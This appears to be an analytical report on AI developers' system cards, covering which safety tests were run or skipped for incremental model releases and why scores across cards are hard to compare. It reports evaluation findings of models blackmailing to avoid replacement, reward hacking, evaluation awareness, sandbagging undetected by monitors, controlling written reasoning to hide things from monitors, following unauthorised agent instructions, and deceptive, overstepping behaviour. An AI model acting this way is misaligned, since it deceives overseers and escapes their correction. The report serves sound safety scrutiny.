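| Model welfare | Preference experiments, conversations between copies of the model and outside interviews | Automated only: four extra scores on the audit conversations |
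| Reward hacking | Three groups of coding tests | In full |
| Human uplift trial in biology | One trial | Not run |
| Expert red-teaming in biology | Two rounds | Not run |
| Other biology tests | Seven | Automated only: five |
| AI research and software | Two coding tests, two research suites and a staff survey | Automated only: one coding test and the unsaturated part of the first suite; second suite and survey not run |
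| Cybersecurity | Several kinds of hacking challenge, including simulated networks | In part: a figure for 35 public challenges |
| Government testers | Institutes in the US and the UK | Not run |

Cost and saturation account for most of the omissions, but they don't explain why Anthropic dropped its second AI research suite. That suite is automated, and it was far from saturated in May, when Opus 4 scored 0.355 against a threshold of 0.6. The only reason in the addendum is that the release was incremental. Cost and saturation also don't explain the omission of StrongREJECT, which is automated too. In May, an attacking model found at least one successful jailbreak for 18.21% of the StrongREJECT prompts when Opus 4 answered without extended reasoning, so the score had plenty of room to rise or fall.

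One test became larger. The automated audit had two conversations per scenario in May and four in August, with more scenarios as well.

### Changes in behaviour

For plain requests, Anthropic re-ran Opus 4 as a baseline on the same revised prompts it used for Opus 4.1. It reports that Opus 4.1 responded harmlessly to 98.76% (±0.29 percentage points) of harmful requests, compared with 97.27% (±0.43) for Opus 4. The share of harmful responses therefore fell from 2.73% to 1.24%, a clear improvement. A reader who instead used the 98.43% reported for Opus 4 in the May card as the baseline would have missed most of this improvement.

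Opus 4.1 refused 0.08% of harmless requests, and Opus 4 refused 0.05%. The margins of error, 0.09 and 0.07 points, are larger than the difference, so the test doesn't show a real increase. The standard bias test also found little change. On questions with enough context to answer, Opus 4.1 was 90.7% accurate and Opus 4 was 91.1% accurate.

Anthropic says that the two models were similar or comparable in several other areas, but gives no figures. These areas are child safety, political bias, malicious use of a computer, malicious coding, and resistance to prompt injection (instructions hidden in a web page or document to take control of an agent). In May, Anthropic had published figures for only the last two. Opus 4 had scored 88% on the malicious coding tests, and had resisted 71% of prompt injections without extra safeguards and 89% with them. Readers of the addendum can't tell whether "very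 similar" for prompt injection means a change of half a point or three points, or whether resistance rose or fell.

The automated audit works by setting one model to question another. A person writes a short instruction, such as trying to get the model to help acquire nuclear weapons, or giving it an opportunity to alter its own safeguards. An auditor built on Claude Opus 4 then plays out the scenario with the model under test for between 24 and 64 turns. Afterwards, a model scores each conversation from 1 to 10 on eight traits:

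- concerning behaviour of any kind
- cooperation with misuse
- brazen cooperation with misuse, without a pretext or repeated attempts
- unexpected initiative
- deception of the user
- evaluation awareness
- attempts to report wrongdoing to outsiders
- actions aimed only at self-preservation

Anthropic warns that the absolute scores depend heavily on the choice of scenarios and that only the differences between models are meaningful. The clearest difference was in cooperation with extreme misuse, where the share of conversations that scored above 5 was about 25% lower for Opus 4.1. Anthropic doesn't give the counts, and a fall from 40 conversations to 30 would be much weaker evidence than a fall from 400 to 300.

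The audit also found a slight increase in evaluation awareness, to about the level of Claude Sonnet 4. Anthropic saw this only in scenarios with clear clues that they were tests, but was still concerned that it might make the results less valid. Some of the drop in cooperation could reflect this awareness. However, Opus 4.1 also improved on plain harmful requests, which have no elaborate scenario to arouse suspicion, so a real change seems more likely.

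Other worrying behaviour persisted, including attempted blackmail. In one scenario, a model learns that the engineer who plans to replace it is having an affair, and blackmail is its only way to avoid replacement. In May, Opus 4 attempted blackmail in 84% of runs of a version in which the replacement model shared its values. In August, Anthropic found no significant difference between Opus 4 and Opus 4.1, although it tested near-identical versions from training rather than the released models.

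Anthropic expected this continuity. It says it built Opus 4.1 in a way that should leave the model's behaviour much the same, but doesn't explain how. It also says the follow-up was meant to catch large unexpected shifts. A lightweight audit is reasonable for that purpose, but it offers much less assurance about rare behaviour or modest shifts.

### The case of reward hacking

Reward hacking means satisfying the letter of a task through a loophole, for example by writing code that outputs the answers a test expects without solving the problem. Anthropic reran all three groups of tests from May and reported six rates. On coding problems that tempt a model to cheat, a classifier found hacks in 9% of Opus 4's attempts and 12% of Opus 4.1's, while hidden tests found them in 13% and 14%. On impossible tasks, the cheating rate went from 51% to 52% with minimal instructions, and from a corrected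 19% to 18% when the models were told not to cheat. The hacking rate fell from 15% to 10% in one training environment and rose from 2% to 3% in another.

Four rates rose and two fell, leaving the average unchanged at about 18%. Anthropic still concluded that Opus 4.1 might be somewhat more likely to hack in real use, which the average alone would not have shown. Anthropic evidently gave less weight to the large fall in one training environment than to the small increases elsewhere, which is sensible because users don't encounter the training environments. This test produced the addendum's clearest warning about the update.

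### Dangerous capabilities

The next table shows selected capability results. The Opus 4 figures for the software and research tasks match those in the May card, which suggests that Anthropic reused them rather than retesting the older model.

| Test | Claude Opus 4 | Claude Opus 4.1 | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology task 1 | 0.84 | 0.86 | 0.80 for ASL-3 |
| Virology task 2 | 0.72 | 0.67 | 0.80 for ASL-3 |
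| Creative biology questions | 0.47 | 0.48 | No clear threshold |
| Hard software problems, out of 42 | 16.6 | 18.4 | More than 21 |
| Speeding up the training of a small language model | 2.993× | 2.837× | 4× |
| Helping a weaker model at a text-based task | 0.625 | 0.425 | 0.9 |
| Writing a compiler, basic tests | 64.44% | 74.4% | 90% |
| Writing a compiler, advanced tests | 9.44% | 6.81% | 90% |
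| Public hacking challenges, out of 35 | 16 | 18 | None |

Most of these differences are small, and Anthropic attributes the lower scores to normal fluctuation. The biology results barely changed. Opus 4.1 made minor gains on two of six computational biology tasks, and both models stayed below the level of concern on four of the six. In a test of designing DNA that would evade screening by the companies that synthesise it, Opus 4.1 still fell far short on one of the necessary steps.

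The hard software problems deserve more attention because one incremental update closed about 40% of the gap to their threshold. They test for an early-warning level below ASL-4, at which a model can do a wide range of software tasks that would take a person two to eight hours. Opus 4 was 4.4 problems short of the threshold and Opus 4.1 was 2.6 short, so two more gains of the same size would pass it. Crossing it would have had few immediate consequences, because Anthropic wanted ASL-3 security in place by then and had already introduced it.

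On the AI research tasks, by contrast, Opus 4.1 did worse than Opus 4 on five of the six and had mixed results on the sixth, the compiler, although Anthropic had advertised the update as better at coding and agentic work. Its best speed-up on a low-level code optimisation task was 58.47×, compared with 72.65× for Opus 4. The update may have made the model slightly worse at this kind of research, but it seems more likely that the tests were too noisy to detect a modest change, especially as several of the scores come from the best run rather than the average. If so, the tests could show that the model was still well below ASL-4, but not whether it had improved.

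### Which omitted tests might have shown something new

Of the omitted tests, the uplift trial took the most labour, and Opus 4's result in May had been close to the acceptable limit. Anthropic gave groups of 8 to 10 people up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon, and the consultancy Deloitte graded the plans. People who had only the internet scored 25% on average, and those who also had Opus 4 scored 63%, an uplift of 2.53×. Anthropic considered an uplift of up to 2.8× acceptable and 5× or more a significant additional risk. Opus 4.1 would have exceeded 2.8× if its uplift had been about 11% higher than Opus 4's.

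Even so, a second trial would probably have taught Anthropic little. A trial of this size could not have reliably detected an 11% change, because each group's average had a margin of 13 percentage points. ASL-3 safeguards were also already in place, so a result a little above the limit would have led to the same decision. The automated virology tasks offered a partial substitute. In May, the uplift trial and the first virology task had both ranked Opus 4 first, Sonnet 4 second and Sonnet 3.7 third. Three models are too few to establish that the automated task can stand in for the uplift trial, but the August virology scores show no sign of a jump.

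The tests for ASL-4 were more relevant to the decision. Anthropic listed six in May, three in biology and three in AI research. In August it repeated only three, one of them only in part, although ruling out ASL-4 was its stated priority. It omitted expert red-teaming in biology, the second research suite and the staff survey.

In the red-teaming, a specialist in bioengineering and biosecurity had spent two days asking versions of Opus 4 for help designing new biological threats. The specialist found that the model helped in at least one place but was about as capable as Sonnet 3.7. Opus 4.1 had no new session, so its ASL-4 case in biology depended on that earlier finding and two automated tests. One was the creative biology test. Anthropic had called this test hard to interpret, warned of a "frog-boiling effect" in which gradual changes hide the crossing of an important threshold, and refused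 to treat the test as strong evidence against ASL-4. In May, it compared Opus 4's score with Sonnet 3.7's 0.41, and in August it compared Opus 4.1's 0.48 with Opus 4's 0.47. Both differences were within the margins of error, but they were measured from different baselines.

The other biology test, the set of computational tasks, is also flawed because models can sometimes find the answers in published research without doing the analysis. This raises scores, so low scores on most of the tasks are still reassuring.

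In AI research, the omitted tests were the ones closest to the skills the update was meant to improve. The second suite uses scaled-down versions of projects that Anthropic's researchers have worked on. For the survey, four staff members each spent more than two hours trying to do their own work with Opus 4, estimated how much more productive it made them, and judged whether it could replace a junior researcher. All four said it could not. Repeating the survey would have taken a few working days at most and measured practical usefulness directly, which the noisy research tasks could not do. Opus 4.1 was very unlikely to cross the threshold, since that required at least half the participants to change their answer or the median estimate of the productivity gain to reach 3×. But a jump in that estimate would have been an early sign of a larger gain than the benchmarks showed.

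In cybersecurity, Anthropic had named attacks on simulated networks as key indicators of catastrophic risk. Opus 4 solved two of four network challenges. For Opus 4.1, Anthropic reported incremental gains on unsaturated challenges but gave a figure only for the public set, which mainly tests narrower skills. It said it ran only a subset of the cyber evaluations because its policy set no formal threshold for cyber capabilities.

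Several of the omitted tests concern behaviour more than capability. Tests in English can't reveal a safety problem that appears only in another language. The omitted conversations with policy experts could have revealed problems that single questions miss. In May, such conversations showed that models sometimes gave answers that were not clearly harmless when a conversation ran long or a user claimed to be doing research. The automated audit tests for some of these problems, but its scenarios are mostly extreme, and ordinary users are more likely to drift into a grey area gradually.

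The effect of omitting the government tests is harder to judge. Anthropic says the US and UK institutes' assessments of Opus 4 remain relevant to the update, but the May card names the subjects the institutes examined without giving any of their findings, so readers cannot assess the conclusion being carried over.

Together, the abridged tests provide good evidence that Opus 4.1 did not need ASL-4 safeguards, but weaker evidence that its practical abilities in software and AI research had barely changed.

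### Reactions to the release

In *Opus 4.1 Is An Incremental Improvement*, the blogger thezvi accepted the principle behind the reduced testing. He argued that there has to be some threshold for full testing, because nobody wants a hypothetical version 4.0.1 to go through a full round. He was glad that Anthropic had run tests its policy did not require. He thought it extremely unlikely that a minor update would cross another important threshold so soon after the move to ASL-3, and very clear that the model did not need ASL-4.

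He wrote that the rule's criteria "seem a little loose" now that Anthropic had applied them to a real release. He presumed that Anthropic agreed, since it had tested the model anyway, but he didn't suggest a stricter figure. The addendum gives his doubt some support, because the policy would have allowed Anthropic to publish nothing about the increases in reward hacking.

He attributed most of the score differences to measurement error and random variation, but he saw a trade-off in the refusal results, with half as many harmful answers but more refusals of harmless requests. The evidence supports the drop in harmful answers, but the increase in needless refusals is too small to distinguish from chance.

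Observers disagreed about how large the update was. Willison (2025), in *Claude Opus 4.1*, thought the small version increase was accurate and described the gains on Anthropic's own benchmarks as very small. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, the score rose from 72.5% to 74.5%. Windsurf, a maker of coding tools, reported a gain on its own test about as large as the one from Sonnet 3.7 to Sonnet 4, which was a major release. Other users noticed no difference. Anthropic quoted Windsurf's result in its launch material, so it is hardly independent. But thezvi also concluded from users' reports that the model had probably improved more as a coding agent than the benchmark scores indicated, and very little at anything else.

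He added that Anthropic changed the system prompt of its Claude.ai chat service at about the same time, partly to reduce sycophancy, and he expected it to be hard to separate the effects of the two changes. The addendum covers only the new model, in which Anthropic found about as much sycophancy as in Opus 4, so if people found Claude less flattering that August, the new prompt is the more likely cause.

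## What developers tested and left out in later updates and smaller models

Developers have released many updates and cheaper models since Claude Opus 4.1, and they don't always list omitted tests as plainly as Anthropic did then. Sometimes a developer says that it did not run a test and explains why. In other cases it publishes no result, so outsiders can't tell whether it skipped the test or kept the score private. The table below uses "not run" when the developer says so and "not reported" when a result is missing. The sources are OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025), its documents on the August versions of GPT-5.6 and on GPT-6 Astra, and Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 5.5.

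| Release | Document | Tests run | Omitted or carried over | Reason given | Outside testing | Main baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 Instant and Thinking, November 2025 | Addendum to the GPT-5 card | Disallowed content, jailbreaks, images, early measurements in live use | Not reported: any capability scores | Same High rating in biology as GPT-5; no plausible chance of High elsewhere | Not reported | GPT-5 Thinking; two versions of GPT-5 Instant |
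| GPT-5.6 Sol and Luna, August 2026 | Separate card that leans on the July card | Eight areas of behaviour and quality, plus biology and cybersecurity | Not run: AI self-improvement, one Critical biology test. Not reported: four cyber tests | Similar to the July version; result could not change the rating; none for the cyber tests | Not reported | GPT-5.5 Instant |
| GPT-6 Sol, September 2026 | Appendix to the Astra card | Behaviour, alignment, monitoring, biology, cybersecurity, AI self-improvement | No capability test listed as omitted | – | None reported for dangerous capabilities | GPT-5.6 Sol |
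| GPT-6 Luna, September 2026 | Same appendix | Most of the tests run on GPT-6 Sol | Not run: Critical biology tests, control over written reasoning. Not reported: simulated coding work, evading monitors | Lower biology scores than GPT-5.6 Sol; past practice | None reported for dangerous capabilities | GPT-5.6 Luna |
| Claude Opus 5.5, September 2026 | Full system card | Dangerous capabilities, cybersecurity, harmlessness, safety as an agent | Carried over: overall risk from misalignment | Assessment unchanged since the August 2026 Risk Report | Yes | Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 |

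These releases don't show a steady decline in testing. OpenAI published far more results for the August 2026 update than for GPT-5.1.

### From GPT-5.1 to the August update

For GPT-5.1, OpenAI published what it called baseline safety metrics. It had recently expanded its pre-release tests to cover mental health and emotional reliance, meaning an unhealthy attachment to ChatGPT. GPT-5.1 Thinking did slightly worse than GPT-5 Thinking on harassment, hateful language and sexual content, and on self-harm prompts that included images. OpenAI released the model anyway and said it was working on improvements.

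OpenAI covered GPT-5.1's dangerous capabilities in one paragraph, without scores. It kept GPT-5's High rating in biology and the safeguards that came with it. For cybersecurity and AI self-improvement (the ability to speed up AI research), it tested near-final checkpoints and concluded that the model had no plausible chance of reaching High. It didn't say which tests it ran or how close the model came.

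The harm from a mistake depends on which conclusion the developer carries over. If GPT-5.1 was less capable in biology than GPT-5, OpenAI applied some unnecessary safeguards. But if GPT-5.1 was more capable in cybersecurity than the checkpoints suggested, the public received a model with too few. A developer can reasonably keep a High rating on limited evidence, but it needs much better evidence to keep a finding that a model is below High.

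A week after the GPT-5.1 addendum, OpenAI published a separate *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max System Card* for a coding model. In December it presented GPT-5.2 in *Update to GPT-5 System Card*, which describes the safety measures as largely the same as those in the GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 documents. OpenAI used three kinds of title within a month (addendum, system card and update), and someone checking GPT-5.2's safeguards may need to read those two earlier documents as well.

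OpenAI tested the August 2026 update to GPT-5.6 much more broadly. It published results on disallowed content, teen safety, images, mental health, jailbreaks, prompt injection, medical answers and factual errors, and ran biology and cybersecurity tests. It measured safety behaviour at the lowest reasoning setting, because most ChatGPT use is at that level, and dangerous capabilities at the highest, to find their upper limit. Both choices are sensible, but the update gave paying users a slider for reasoning effort, and OpenAI reported no results on disallowed content or mental health for the higher settings.

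OpenAI says it skipped the AI self-improvement tests because Sol is similar to the July version, but it doesn't name the tests this comparison is based on. It also doesn't mention Luna in this explanation, although its conclusion covers both models.

The other omission was one of three tests for the Critical level in biology, on predicting how well variants of a virus's outer shell work. OpenAI was using a majority rule, and Sol had already fallen short on the other two tests, on predicting which proteins bind to a target and on designing DNA, so the third could not have changed the rating. This is a better reason for skipping a test than similarity to an earlier model, because it holds whatever the missing score would have been. But the July Sol had scored 0.529 against a threshold of 0.600, and a new score would have shown whether that gap was closing.

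OpenAI's overview lists four cyber tests, but the card has no results for any of them and doesn't explain why. One of the four, VulnLMP, is the test for the Critical level. In it, a model searches for flaws in widely used software and tries to write working exploits. The other three, ExploitBench, ExploitGym and SEC-Bench Pro, are informational. OpenAI rated the models below Critical because their measured capabilities were similar to those of the July versions.

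The published results only partly support that comparison. In simulated attacks on computer networks, the August Sol passed 10 of 12 scenarios, while GPT-5.5 Thinking had passed 12 of 13. There is no sign of a jump in capability, but the table omits the July versions, so readers can't check the similarity directly.

The August models also use the July models' safeguards. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), human experts and external testers looked for gaps in these safeguards, and an automated search for jailbreaks used more than 700,000 GPU hours. The company adapts the safeguards to each model's capabilities. For example, it gave Sol and Terra new classifiers that monitor answers as they are generated and can intervene. If OpenAI underestimates a smaller model's capabilities, that model may get weaker safeguards as well as fewer tests.

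### GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna and the autumn updates

OpenAI ran both the High and Critical biology tests on GPT-6 Sol, along with the AI self-improvement tests it had skipped for the August update. It ran fewer tests on GPT-6 Luna, and considered the Critical biology tests unnecessary because Luna had scored below GPT-5.6 Sol on every High-level biology test. The appendix table of High-level scores leaves out GPT-5.6 Sol, so readers have to look elsewhere to check this.

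OpenAI also left Luna out of the tests of how well a model can control its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it answers. In these tests, a model has to follow an instruction about the reasoning itself, such as alternating capital and small letters. A model that can do this might also be able to hide something from OpenAI's monitors, which check the reasoning for signs of misbehaviour.

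Results depend heavily on the length of the reasoning, so OpenAI compared models on reasoning of 750 to 1,250 tokens (chunks of text). GPT-5.5 Thinking followed the instructions in 1.7% of cases, GPT-5.6 Sol in 16.1%, GPT-6 Sol in 23.2% and GPT-6 Astra in 60.9%.

The only reason OpenAI gives for leaving out Luna is that it did the same in previous system cards. That is a weak reason when models' control over their reasoning is changing so quickly. This control increased between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Sol, although OpenAI found no clear improvement in cyber skills, so the result of one test doesn't predict the result of the other. Luna probably has less control over its reasoning than GPT-6 Sol, but no published figure confirms this.

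OpenAI had left out smaller models in July too. Before releasing GPT-5.6, it took past ChatGPT conversations, had the new model rewrite the last reply in each, and graded the results. This simulation predicted that disallowed sexual content would rise from 0.05% to 0.07% of replies. OpenAI ran it only on Sol, not on the smaller Terra and Luna, and said it was still expanding use of the method.

GPT-6 Luna soon changed again. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) appeared on October 7, two weeks after the original appendix, with sections on disallowed content, teen safety, jailbreaks, prompt injection, health, factual errors and alignment. OpenAI also lists an addendum for a further Luna update on October 29, the third version of the model in 37 days.

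Help Net Security reports that GPT-6.1 Terra, the October model that reached the Critical level in cybersecurity, keeps the protections OpenAI built for Astra. Reusing the safeguards of a model with the higher rating is the cautious choice. OpenAI also published new behavioural results comparing GPT-6.1 Terra with GPT-5.6 Terra. On prompts designed to cause errors, the error rate at low reasoning effort fell from 53.6% for the older model to 16.7%.

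GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol followed in November, 75 days after the release of GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has separate sections on High and Critical capabilities in biology, Critical capabilities in cybersecurity, High capabilities in AI self-improvement, and the threats that its safeguards address. Judging by the card's scope, this point version looks like a major release. In his review, *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) wrote that many results in such a card look exactly as expected and matter only if something later goes wrong, and he tried to skip those.

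### Anthropic's longer system cards

Anthropic publishes a great deal even for upgrades. Its card for Claude Opus 4.8 has 244 pages, but the company based its main risk conclusions on its earlier assessment of a stronger model, so a long card with many new measurements can still depend on an older judgement.

According to Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 5*, Anthropic judged Claude Opus 5 against the more powerful Mythos models. Anthropic treated Opus 5 as having crossed any capability threshold that it had treated earlier models as crossing. It concluded that Opus 5 was below the thresholds Mythos had not reached, because it found the models roughly equal in capability. Mowshowitz thought this made sense, but he objected that the tests of autonomous work were fully saturated and that Anthropic was relying on impressions instead.

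He also questioned the biology conclusion. Opus 5 did slightly better than Mythos 5 on virology, yet Anthropic gave it less restrictive biology classifiers than it gave Claude Fable 5. Anthropic's reason was that Opus 5 wasted effort checking its own work and misjudged how much a task required. These habits may be easier to change than a lack of knowledge, so a conclusion that depends on them needs rechecking after every update.

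Anthropic did make a new assessment for the Claude Opus 5.5 card, concluding that the model could help make known chemical or biological weapons but not new ones. Opus 5.5 differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1 and had not improved on several weaknesses that Anthropic had considered disqualifying in Mythos 5.1. This time, Anthropic applied the expanded biological safeguards it uses for Fable.

For AI research, Anthropic could not argue that it had already assessed a stronger model, because Opus 5.5 matched or slightly exceeded Mythos 5.1. It relied instead on more direct evidence. It saw no sustained doubling of its pace of development due to AI, and external testing supported its conclusion. For misalignment, it kept its August 2026 Risk Report's overall finding that the risk of catastrophic harm was low.

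Mowshowitz prefers Anthropic's approach to OpenAI's shorter cards. In *GPT 5.5*, he called that model's card stingy and doubted that its tests would detect a new alignment problem or dangerous capability. He was still fairly confident in the model, partly because early users had not reported anything alarming. He would like each developer to run every safety test that any of them runs, which would also make their models easier to compare.

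### Missing and late reports

OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card in April 2025. Its later card for GPT-5.4 Thinking did not cover GPT-5.4 Pro.

GPT-5.5 Pro used the same underlying model as GPT-5.5 with far more computing power, and OpenAI tested it separately only where it thought the difference mattered. Mowshowitz found this acceptable in most cases. However, more computing power can make a large difference in capability evaluations. On SEC-Bench Pro, a test of finding software flaws, OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Sol performed about equally when they wrote similar amounts, but GPT-5.6 Sol reached a higher maximum (79.1% compared with 66.3%) by writing more. A developer that tests only the standard version could miss a similar gain in the Pro version.

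Other reports came late, such as the addendum on ChatGPT's October 2025 update. OpenAI meant the update to help people in distress, and more than 170 mental health experts contributed to it. OpenAI reported that responses falling short of its standards decreased by 65–80%. Waiting for the addendum would have delayed a safety improvement, but releasing the update first meant that people used the new version for more than three weeks before they could read its test results.

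In November, OpenAI found that its next update, GPT-5.1 Instant, did slightly worse than the October version on the company's tests of mental health and emotional reliance, though better than the August version. A comparison with the August version alone would have shown improvement on every content test.

### The argument from a model already assessed

When OpenAI and Anthropic carry over a finding that a model is below a threshold, they generally rely on an argument with four steps:

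1. The developer tests a reference model for a dangerous ability and finds that it is below the threshold.
2. The new model does no better than the reference model on other tests.
3. A model that does no better on those tests has no more of the dangerous ability.
4. The new model is therefore below the threshold too.

GPT-6 Luna's reference model was GPT-5.6 Sol, and the other tests were the High-level biology tests. The first two steps are measurements, but the third is an assumption.

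Some evidence supports this assumption. Models that are good at one task tend to be good at related ones. Luna scored below GPT-6 Sol on all four High-level biology tests. On SEC-Bench Pro, GPT-6 Astra scored 85.4%, GPT-6 Sol 66.3% and Luna 34.2%. On a set of recently disclosed software flaws, their highest scores were 31.5%, 5.5% and 0%, respectively. In cybersecurity, at least, a model in this family that does worse on one test seems to do worse in general.

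In biology, however, the High and Critical tests measure different skills. OpenAI uses the High tests to check whether a model could help a novice with laboratory work, mainly by troubleshooting. The Critical tests cover designing biological material and predicting how it will behave, which is relevant to experts who want to create something new. A model could be poor at explaining why a procedure failed but good at predicting the effects of a mutation.

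OpenAI ran the Critical tests on three models, so the assumption can be checked. The last column shows how much of the gap between GPT-5.6 Sol and the threshold was closed by the better of the two GPT-6 models.

| Critical biology test | Threshold | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6 Sol | Distance closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virus shell packaging (correlation) | 0.600 | 0.529 | 0.528 | 0.534 | 7% |
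| Protein function (R²) | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.273 | 33% |
| Coronavirus cell entry (composite score) | 0.75 | 0.43 | 0.45 | 0.463 | 10% |
| Co-evolution of phages and plasmids (prediction error, lower is better) | 9.40 or less | 11.35 | 12.58 | 12.9 | None |

The three models ranked in a different order on each test. Astra is the strongest overall, but it did worse than GPT-5.6 Sol on two of the four tests and worse than GPT-6 Sol on two.

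Random variation could easily explain some of these differences. Astra trailed GPT-5.6 Sol by only 0.001 on virus shells. If the test had 1,000 items, chance alone could shift either model's correlation by about 0.02. The gap between Astra and GPT-6 Sol on cell entry was also small, at 0.013. The table has no margins of error, so neither gap is good evidence that one model is better.

Random variation is a less convincing explanation for the phage result. GPT-5.6 Sol missed the threshold by 1.95, and Astra's score was 1.23 worse. OpenAI reported the Astra score that came closest to the threshold, from a version trained to be helpful without the usual refusals, so refusals or an unlucky run are unlikely causes. GPT-6 Sol did worse still, and OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6 Sol and Luna* says the company trained it with methods similar to Astra's. This suggests a real difference between the two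 generations, although not necessarily in biological knowledge. The test heavily penalises confident wrong predictions, so overconfidence could also produce worse scores.

The third step therefore does not always hold. OpenAI's conclusion about Luna is still probably right, because GPT-5.6 Sol was well short of all four thresholds. Even Astra closed only a third of the distance on the test where it improved most. Luna would have to gain about three times as much as Astra did to reach that test's threshold, although it is weaker than GPT-5.6 Sol at laboratory troubleshooting. OpenAI could have made a stronger case by citing these distances alongside Luna's lower scores.

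The same reasoning would be much riskier for a model close to a threshold. If GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 0.55 on protein function, a gain as large as Astra's would have taken a model past 0.60. A developer can decide when to test again by checking whether the distance to the threshold is much greater than the usual variation between similar models.

Smaller models don't always score lower on the High-level tests. In August, GPT-5.6 Luna scored 82.97% on OpenAI's questions about practical laboratory knowledge, higher than GPT-5.6 Sol. Under the rule OpenAI applied to GPT-6 Luna in September, this result would have been enough to require separate Critical tests. It should be read with some caution because OpenAI counted refusals as correct answers to avoid underestimating the models, so a model could have scored higher by refusing more often.

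Price is an equally poor guide to danger, since GPT-6.1 Terra is cheap but was rated Critical. A low price can even add to the risk because an attacker can afford more attempts. Mowshowitz raised this point about Opus 5, which was faster than Fable 5 and cost half as much. He accepted that models with similar capability should get the same rating, provided someone had confirmed that price and speed made no difference.

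The second step can also fail, because a low score shows limited ability only if the model tried its best. When OpenAI put Astra under adversarial conditions, the model could deliberately underperform on tests without its monitors detecting it. OpenAI gives no evidence that Luna did this, and GPT-6 Sol was worse than Astra at evading monitors that read only its reasoning. But OpenAI left Luna out of the tests of control over written reasoning, which would have provided some evidence about how easily Luna could hide such behaviour.

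### Why behaviour needs separate tests

Even a perfect capability comparison would not show how a model behaves, and a weaker model may deceive users or exceed its instructions more often than a stronger one.

In one of its alignment tests, OpenAI gave models a browsing task in which they could find a message board, apparently used by other AI agents, with instructions to do something unauthorised. Among the runs in which the model found the board, GPT-5.6 Sol carried out the unauthorised action in 52%, GPT-6 Sol in 11% and Astra in none. Luna never did so either, although it found the board less often. GPT-6 Sol is less capable than Astra and OpenAI trained it with similar methods, but it would have been wrong to conclude from Astra's result that GPT-6 Sol would behave as well.

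Behaviour can also differ between models with the same risk ratings. GPT-6 Sol scored 0.957 for safety on cyber requests from ordinary chat, down from 0.983 for GPT-5.6 Sol. On the most dangerous biology prompts, it scored 0.998, up from 0.943 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

Anthropic found similarly mixed results. In multi-turn conversations, Claude Opus 5.5 did better than Opus 5 on biological weapons but worse on surveillance and influence operations. When Anthropic tested it as an agent without the extra safeguards used in its products, Opus 5.5 refused malicious requests less often than any other model in the comparison. It also helped most often with legitimate and dual-use security work, so the same change may have made it both more useful and easier to misuse.

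In September 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a point release planned for October, because of its behaviour in internal tests. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and sometimes failed to disclose accurately what it had done. It also tended to go beyond its authorised tasks without checking back.

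In a statement quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI won't release next Astra model over safety worries*, Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the update had made progress on "model laziness", the tendency to give up when a task becomes difficult. Jain described a trade-off between staying within scope and continuing to work through obstacles, so training a model to be more persistent can make it more useful but also more likely to overstep its authority.

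## Why a score in one system card often cannot be compared with a score in another

In May 2025, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4 cheated on 5% of a set of impossible coding tasks when its instructions forbade cheating. In an August addendum, it reported 18% for Claude Opus 4.1 and, in a footnote, corrected the figure for Opus 4 to 19%, which puts the two models about level. A reader who compared the 18% with the original 5% would have wrongly concluded that the update was more than three times as likely to cheat.

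The correction also lowered Claude Sonnet 4's rate from 10% to 7%, and Opus 4, which had looked like the better of the two models from May, now looked much worse. The instruction not to cheat was less effective than it had seemed. Opus 4 cheated on 51% of the tasks with minimal instructions, and the ban had appeared to prevent about nine-tenths of that cheating. The corrected figure is a little over six-tenths.

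A correction doesn't always appear where readers would look for it. Anthropic took another four weeks to fix the May card, and its two documents were inconsistent until then. The addendum also corrects two of the five criteria in a test of evading DNA screening, but the May card's change log doesn't list that correction.

OpenAI's change logs are also incomplete. Nineteen days after it published the Astra card, OpenAI revised Astra's scores on HealthBench, a test of medical answers, because it had misconfigured the test. The log gives the date and cause of the change but not the old scores. Someone who copied the original score can see that it has changed, but they can't tell which scores in other people's work came from the faulty run unless they have an old copy of the card.

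Even a correction to a card's wording can affect a comparison. Six days after publishing the Claude Opus 4.8 card, Anthropic changed the description of one test from "a 1M token limit" to "an unlimited token budget". Anyone who had repeated the test under the original limit would have given their own model a smaller token budget than Anthropic used.

### What can change between two cards

The simplest cause of a false comparison is an error in one of the scores, but more often both scores are correct and the developer measured them differently. In the August GPT-5.6 card, OpenAI warns that policies, graders, datasets and other details change over time, so readers should generally not compare scores from earlier cards directly with the new ones. It repeats the warning in the Astra card.

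**Prompts and languages.** The same model, Opus 4, gave harmful answers to 1.57% of harmful requests in May 2025 and 2.73% in August, a larger rise than the margins of error would explain. For the August test, Anthropic dropped every language except English, replaced a few prompts and added new policy areas. Outsiders can't tell which of these changes made the test harder.

Sometimes a developer retires a test. The August version of GPT-5.6 Sol scored a perfect 1.000 on a test involving instructions hidden in connected apps. A month later, OpenAI dropped that test because recent models had saturated it, and instead reported results against attacks by GPT-Red. Readers therefore can't use these scores to track the risk over time.

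Training data can also make an old test easier. GPT-6 Sol scored 81.7% on ExploitBench, which asks a model to turn known software flaws into attacks. OpenAI suspects that this score is inflated because the model may have seen those flaws in training. On a version with flaws disclosed between June and August 2026, the model's best success rate was 5.5%. The two versions may also differ in difficulty, so familiarity may not explain the whole gap. A newer model has usually had more chance to see the answers to an old test, and the higher score that results can look like a gain in skill.

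The August card has two self-harm scores for GPT-5.6 Sol, 0.934 and 0.901. For the first, OpenAI graded only the final answer in each conversation. For the second, it graded every answer in simulated conversations with a difficult user. The prompts also differ, so readers can't tell from these scores whether the model gets worse as a conversation continues.

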